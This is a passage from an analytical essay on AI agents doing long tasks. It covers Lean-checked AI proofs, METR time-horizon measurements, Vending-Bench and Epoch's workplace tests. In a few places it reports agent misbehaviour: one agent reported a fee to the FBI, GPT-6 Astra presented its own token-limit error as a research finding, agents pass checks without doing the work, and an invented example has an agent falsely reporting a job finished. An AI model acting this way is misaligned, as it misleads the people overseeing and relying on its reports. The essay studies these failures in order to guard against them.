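|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 pages of articles | 43.1 million lines of Lean | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | a proof by mathematicians | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days |
| Bun | about 535,000 lines of Zig | the same program in Rust | 11 days |

People steered all four projects, and companies seldom announce failed attempts, so these cases can't show how often such projects succeed.

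### Errors that never become input

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof must be accepted by a small trusted program called the kernel. If a step in an agent's proof of a lemma, a minor theorem used in larger ones, doesn't follow, Lean rejects the lemma and returns an error message, and the agent tries again. Other agents can build on the lemma before it has a proof, but only if a placeholder called *sorry* stands in for the missing part. Lean tracks every result that depends on a placeholder, so nobody can mistake one for finished work.

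This also removes the difficulty of noticing that an earlier passage matters, which seems to trouble story-writing models most. Lean must be able to trace the grounds for every step of a proof. If Anna's story were a Lean proof, the line in which she turns the ring on her finger would require an established statement that she has the ring. The story has established only that her brother has it, so Lean would reject the line. English sentences don't have to pass such a check, so the same mistake goes into chapter 30, and chapter 31 can build on it.

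The constant-rate formula extends easily to cover a checker. Say that a writer makes *r* errors per unit of length, that the checker catches a share *c* of them, and that the writer repairs each one without adding another. Errors then survive at the rate *r*(1 − *c*), and the chance that a work of length *L* contains none is

*P*(no errors) = exp(−*r*(1 − *c*)*L*)

Take the novelist from the earlier example, who makes 0.5 contradictions per 10,000 words, and a novel of 100,000 words:

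| Share of errors caught | Contradictions left | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 55% | 2.25 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The second row shows roughly what the ConStory-Bench detector would achieve, since it found 55 per cent of planted errors. Story systems that repair their drafts depend on a judge model of this kind, so they have a much lower *c* than Lean's kernel.

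The gap matters far more in a proof of 17.4 million lines. If Claude made one mistake per 100 lines, a rate guessed only for illustration, it would make 174,000 mistakes. A checker that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss 174. For an even chance of a flawless proof, the checker could miss no more than about one mistake in 250,000. The kernel can meet that standard because it applies fixed rules to every step, however long the proof is.

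Proof checking is also fast. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker, con-leche, checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The proof is as long as 1,300 novels, more than any judge model could read in that time.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 allows a rough comparison between checked and unchecked work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, notes that about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error later led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Three cases are weak evidence, but a sign error is the sort of mistake Lean would have caught.

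Humans also make mistakes at this length. When Axiom's agents translated the classification, they found many minor faults in the published articles, which about 100 mathematicians had written. These included typographical errors and missing conditions. The agents also found 34 noteworthy deviations that had to be resolved, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project took a different route from the published argument. The theorem still holds because each fault could be repaired where it occurred.

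### What later parts need to know

A checker keeps errors from spreading, and lemmas let agents that each see a tiny fraction of a proof contribute to it. A lemma's statement is its interface, and later steps use only that, so nobody who uses the lemma has to read its proof, however long it is.

The Riemann proof is an example. Its difficult part is an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers, and a separate argument derives the hypothesis from that bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, reports that the kernel accepted this argument on its own, with the bound as an assumption. Anyone working on the argument needed the statement of the bound but could ignore the vast amount of arithmetic behind it.

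A function in a program works the same way. A programmer who calls a sorting function needs to know that it takes a list and returns it in order, but not how it does so.

Dependencies also stay shallow. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, the longest chain in which each file depends on the next has 203 links. The 175,187 files average about 99 lines each and are arranged in about 200 levels. That is about 860 files per level, so a team of agents could in principle write most of the proof in parallel. In a novel, by contrast, any fact can matter in any later scene.

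Sealed lemmas also make finished work reusable. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents about 16 million lines of code based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People and agents can import its theorems into new proofs without reading the original proofs.

NstAgent's record of the story attempts the same thing, using character snapshots as the interface to connect chapters. But readers will still object if the church moves across the river between chapters, which no snapshot would show. A lemma is safer because Lean lets later steps rely on nothing about it except its statement.

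### An ending that already exists

Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had long contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody could change the statement to suit the proof. To make sure, volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Axiom's agents formalized the classification by following the route that mathematicians had taken decades earlier. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start and track the work through 100 milestones. The Bun rewrite had a working original, so a programmer unsure what the new version should do in an odd case could run the old one.

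These three cases are therefore weak evidence about whether models can plan, because people had already done much of the planning. The Riemann proof is a stronger test. Alpöge guided the early part of the search, but there was no complete argument to copy, and the two of them worked out the route as they went. A wrong turn in such a search wastes time but can be left out of the finished proof, whereas a new idea in chapter 30 of a novel has to be reconciled with 29 chapters written without it.

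Loose ends also do less harm in a proof than in a novel, where a dropped plot thread disappoints readers. An unused lemma adds clutter but doesn't make the theorem any less true.

### What the 17 million lines contained

The original Lean proof contained a good deal of clutter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes how volunteers took it apart. The final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the code, about 1.1 million lines. The rest built the tools for it, and much of that was established mathematics missing from Lean's library. Only one file had any comments.

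Building a missing library accounts for some of the length, but not most of it. The compact version contains both the library and the final argument in 76,000 lines, about a fifteenth of the length of the original's final argument alone. Even the readable edition that Sernau's team wrote, which includes explanations, has only about 300,000 lines of code.

Removing the excess piece by piece had been slow. A program that deleted everything the final theorem didn't use could cut at most about 8 per cent, and the remainder never compiled. With other edits, volunteers cut the proof by about a fifth in six days, to 13.7 million lines, according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

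Sernau has described his approach only briefly. He expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, which let him simplify across module boundaries, and then divided it into modules again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the new code, while Sernau and his colleagues mostly supplied direction and suggestions.

The boundaries that let agents work without reading one another's proofs also kept them from noticing that they were duplicating work. The kernel doesn't flag this, because it accepts a roundabout proof as readily as a direct one. But it does make drastic rewrites safe. An editor who cuts a novel by nine tenths has to reread all of it, whereas Sernau and Claude could replace any part of the proof and use the checker to see whether the theorem still held.

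The shorter proof was then hard to shorten further. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on his own shorter version, reports that contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes in two days, but the number of declarations behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5 per cent. He thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where no small edit helps and only a larger rethinking would.

Understanding of these proofs has lagged behind checking. When Sernau released the short version, no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, was already 265 pages long on 22 November, and it still derived the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) broadly favour using AI for this work, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they warn that formalising everything in haste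 would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### What a checker misses

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem its writer had in mind. Buzzard gives an example on Xena. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean lets the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a solution. Lean accepts the careless version as a well-formed statement, even though it is false and no proof of it could compile.

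A true statement can also prove less than readers think. Of about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't include a statement of the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume so.

Long statements are harder to check. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and as of mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He regards Axiom's proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and the agents couldn't have proved a false theorem.

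Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the statement it was given. He has not seen an agent try this unprompted. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers, 36 at the latest count, and Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Several of these checkers accepted the Riemann proof, so a single bug is very unlikely to have let an error through.

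Programs such as Bun have less protection. The Rust compiler rejects code with mismatched types and many kinds of memory error, and a test suite runs the program on chosen inputs, but neither covers everything the program might do. A calendar function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gets 2100 wrong. In the formula, a test suite has a *c* below 1 that nobody knows exactly, and the errors it misses tend to be in cases that whoever wrote the tests didn't think of.

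A maintainer, the person who looks after a software project, may also refuse code that passes the tests because it duplicates something the project already has, or because the next programmer won't be able to follow it. Compilers don't check for these problems, which resemble the ones an editor finds in a novel. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from October 2026, grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

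## How far does the same weakness limit long-running agents?

Most of the long work that people give to AI agents is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a novel. A compiler or a test suite can check parts of it, but no program can tell whether the agent has done everything the user wanted. In the parts that can't be checked this way, an agent can go wrong in much the same ways as a machine-written story. The task failures in this table are invented examples.

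| Long story | Long task |
|---|---|
| Anna wears a ring that she gave away 28 chapters earlier | The agent edits a file that the user's first message told it to leave alone |
| The summary moves Dr Vale's year of birth from 1961 to 1963 | The agent's notes list a payment as pending after it has gone through |
| The scenes are lively, but the plot never nears its ending | The agent, asked to make a web page load faster, gradually redesigns it |
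| A plot thread never returns | The agent reports that the job is finished, but two of the ten files are missing |

An agent has a large advantage over a model writing a story, because it can look up much of what it has lost track of. Files, databases and test results hold most of the world state outside the model.

The advantage of having files to check is smaller than it sounds. The agent still has to realise that it should check them, and story-writing models also seem to fail at this step. Some of the state, such as a remark in the user's first message, is not in any file, so compaction can lose it.

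### Simulated businesses and shifting goals

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a small daily fee. No single step was hard, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who played, but its worst run ended with $476.

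Every model had runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery date, try to restock before the goods had arrived, and base its next decisions on the failure. One agent eventually reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. This pattern is closer to compounding error than anything in Wan and Chen's novels. The collapses had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so lost text was probably not the main cause.

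Arike and colleagues tested goal drift in the same year. They gave an agent a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured it to pursue other goals. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting instructions, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context. Both studies used models that are now old, so they show how agents fail on long tasks but not how often current agents do.

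### What a time horizon measures

Researchers usually describe how long a task an agent can handle by its time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement has three steps:

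1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve in a March analysis of its own method. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

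*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), so the 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. The figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do two hours of an employee's job.

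METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system. As in writing a novel, later work depends on earlier work, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### Horizons in 2026

In its first paper, METR attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Long tasks require both, and both have improved quickly. In its revised suite of 228 tasks, METR found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019, it doubled about every 196 days.

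The time horizons are much less certain than their growth trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

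The time horizons of AI agents have become hard to measure. METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. On METR's private tasks, the horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes.

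The estimate also depends on how the model does on very easy tasks. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few odd failures on short tasks make it shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities have kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises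 a report in MIT Technology Review. Earlier in November, METR had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a verifiable result, based mostly on the model's work on speeding up the training of a small language model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September the company's agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February was roughly right, "a few days" by September is about what recent doubling times would predict.

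### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. That is the constant-rate formula with human working time as the length, and it gives each agent a half-life, *h*:

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life is the same thing as the 50 per cent horizon. The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time when *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.32*h*. So if Ord is right, an agent's 80 per cent horizon should always be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected some of METR's early figures, and the others come from METR itself:

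| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over an hour | about 0.1 |

All four ratios are below the prediction, and the ratio for the newest model is the furthest below. The two formulas give quite different pictures of GPT-5 away from its 50 per cent horizon:

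| Human working time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| about 4.5 hours | 36% | 25% |
| about 9 hours | 24% | 6% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts and, by METR's curve, better on long ones. But part of the difference may come from the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be nearly 0.3. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some tasks in the "two-hour" group really take 40 minutes and others take six hours. So the ratios alone don't refute Ord.

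One of the curves that METR tried, the Weibull survival curve, contains Ord's formula as a special case:

*P*(success) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the time scale. With *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.67, so a task ten times as long carries about 4.6 times the risk. When METR left out groups of related tasks and predicted them from the rest, this curve did about as well as METR's usual one.

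Repeated attempts at the same task are a stronger test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same failure rate per minute, six attempts would all end the same way on at most 7 per cent of them, but METR found that they did on about two thirds. Errors in the human times would explain only part of this gap. Even if every task's length were as uncertain as METR's own estimates, 80 per cent of which fall within a factor of four of the true time, all six attempts would end the same way on only about a quarter of tasks.

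In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found further evidence against a constant failure rate in METR's results for 26 AI systems. The fitted curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which implies that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Under Ord's formula, however, an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes would succeed on 87 per cent of two-minute tasks and 12.5 per cent of half-hour ones. The curve also implies that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

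So random slips, which would vary between attempts, don't explain most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon. Some tasks contained a step that GPT-5 couldn't do, and longer tasks presumably contain more such steps. Averaging easy and hard tasks together also produces a flatter curve than Ord's, because the hard ones lower success even at short lengths and the easy ones raise it at long lengths. Random slips may still explain the third of tasks with mixed results.

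This differs from long stories, where the density of contradictions stays roughly constant and every writer in Wan and Chen's tests could write each chapter. An agent can use its tools to catch many of its slips, for example by rerunning a test, so its remaining failures more often come from things it can't do at all.

### Work without an automatic score

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a program marks the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking set criteria. The November update has two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

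Models are improving at this too. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The gap probably exists because no program can score the result, a problem that also hampers training on long stories.

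OpenAI found a similar gap in its own laboratory. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists some figures from OpenAI's second report on agents in its research, published on 18 November. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. The kind of work evidently matters a great deal, as well as its length.

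Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models as of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A comparison that matched the models gave smaller ratios of 33 and 41.

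The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated, not measured. The companies' 80 per cent horizons are also very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If one request in five were impossible, the success rate would be below 80 per cent at every task length, so there would be no horizon to report.

Together, the two sets of figures from OpenAI fit the pattern in METR's tests. If agents succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 46 per cent of three-hour ones, METR's formula gives a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is then about 0.1, like that of Opus 4.6. A constant failure rate can't explain how agents inside OpenAI fail at a fair number of short tasks and still complete nearly half of much longer ones.

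### Epoch's own work

The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the marking criteria. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had made it.

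One failure closely resembles a mistake that spreads through a story. In a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Every later step was consistent with the mistake, much as GPT-5.6 Luna's horror story kept using the wrong name for the bishop after it first appeared. Unlike a storyteller, an agent can check its own settings, but GPT-6 Astra evidently didn't connect the blank answers with the limit it had set.

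Other failures had little to do with length. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple one. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Epoch's test is therefore good evidence that agents can't yet replace its staff, but weak evidence that losing coherence over long tasks is the main reason.

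Performance is improving quickly here too. In a trial the previous February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher took from his own job. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the later test of six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

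### Keeping a long task on course

Agents have the most reason to keep an explicit record of facts they can't recover from their environment. For example, an agent can't learn from rereading the code that the user wants the old customer records left alone. Instructions like that belong in a list, along with decisions, the reasons for them, and promises made to other people. The program should copy this list unchanged into every new context window, as NstAgent does with its outline. Each entry should include its source so that the agent or a person can check it.

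Checkpoints divide a long task into stages, with a check at the end of each. Assuming a constant failure rate for simplicity, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours has a 6 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour job in one go. If the only check comes at the end, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours of work. If the job is instead split into eight one-hour stages and the agent repeats any stage that fails its check, each stage takes 1.4 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 11 hours of work.

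But repeating a stage helps only with slips. If a job has four two-hour stages and a third of such stages are beyond the agent, as they were for GPT-5, the agent has only a 20 per cent chance of being able to do all four. Otherwise, no number of attempts will finish the job, and a person or a stronger model has to take over at least one stage. A program can spot this with a simple rule, such as handing a stage over after three failures of the same kind.

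Something other than the model that did the work should check it. A script that rejected any experiment in which more than a few per cent of runs returned no answer would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake. A program can catch unfinished work by comparing what the agent delivers with a list that the user approved at the start. Agents sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the work, so METR has people review any run where this seems to have happened before it publishes a time horizon.

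An agent's record on short tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on long ones, so anyone who plans to use one for week-long jobs needs to test it on many jobs of that length. If ten trial jobs all succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 99 per cent would take 299 successes in a row.
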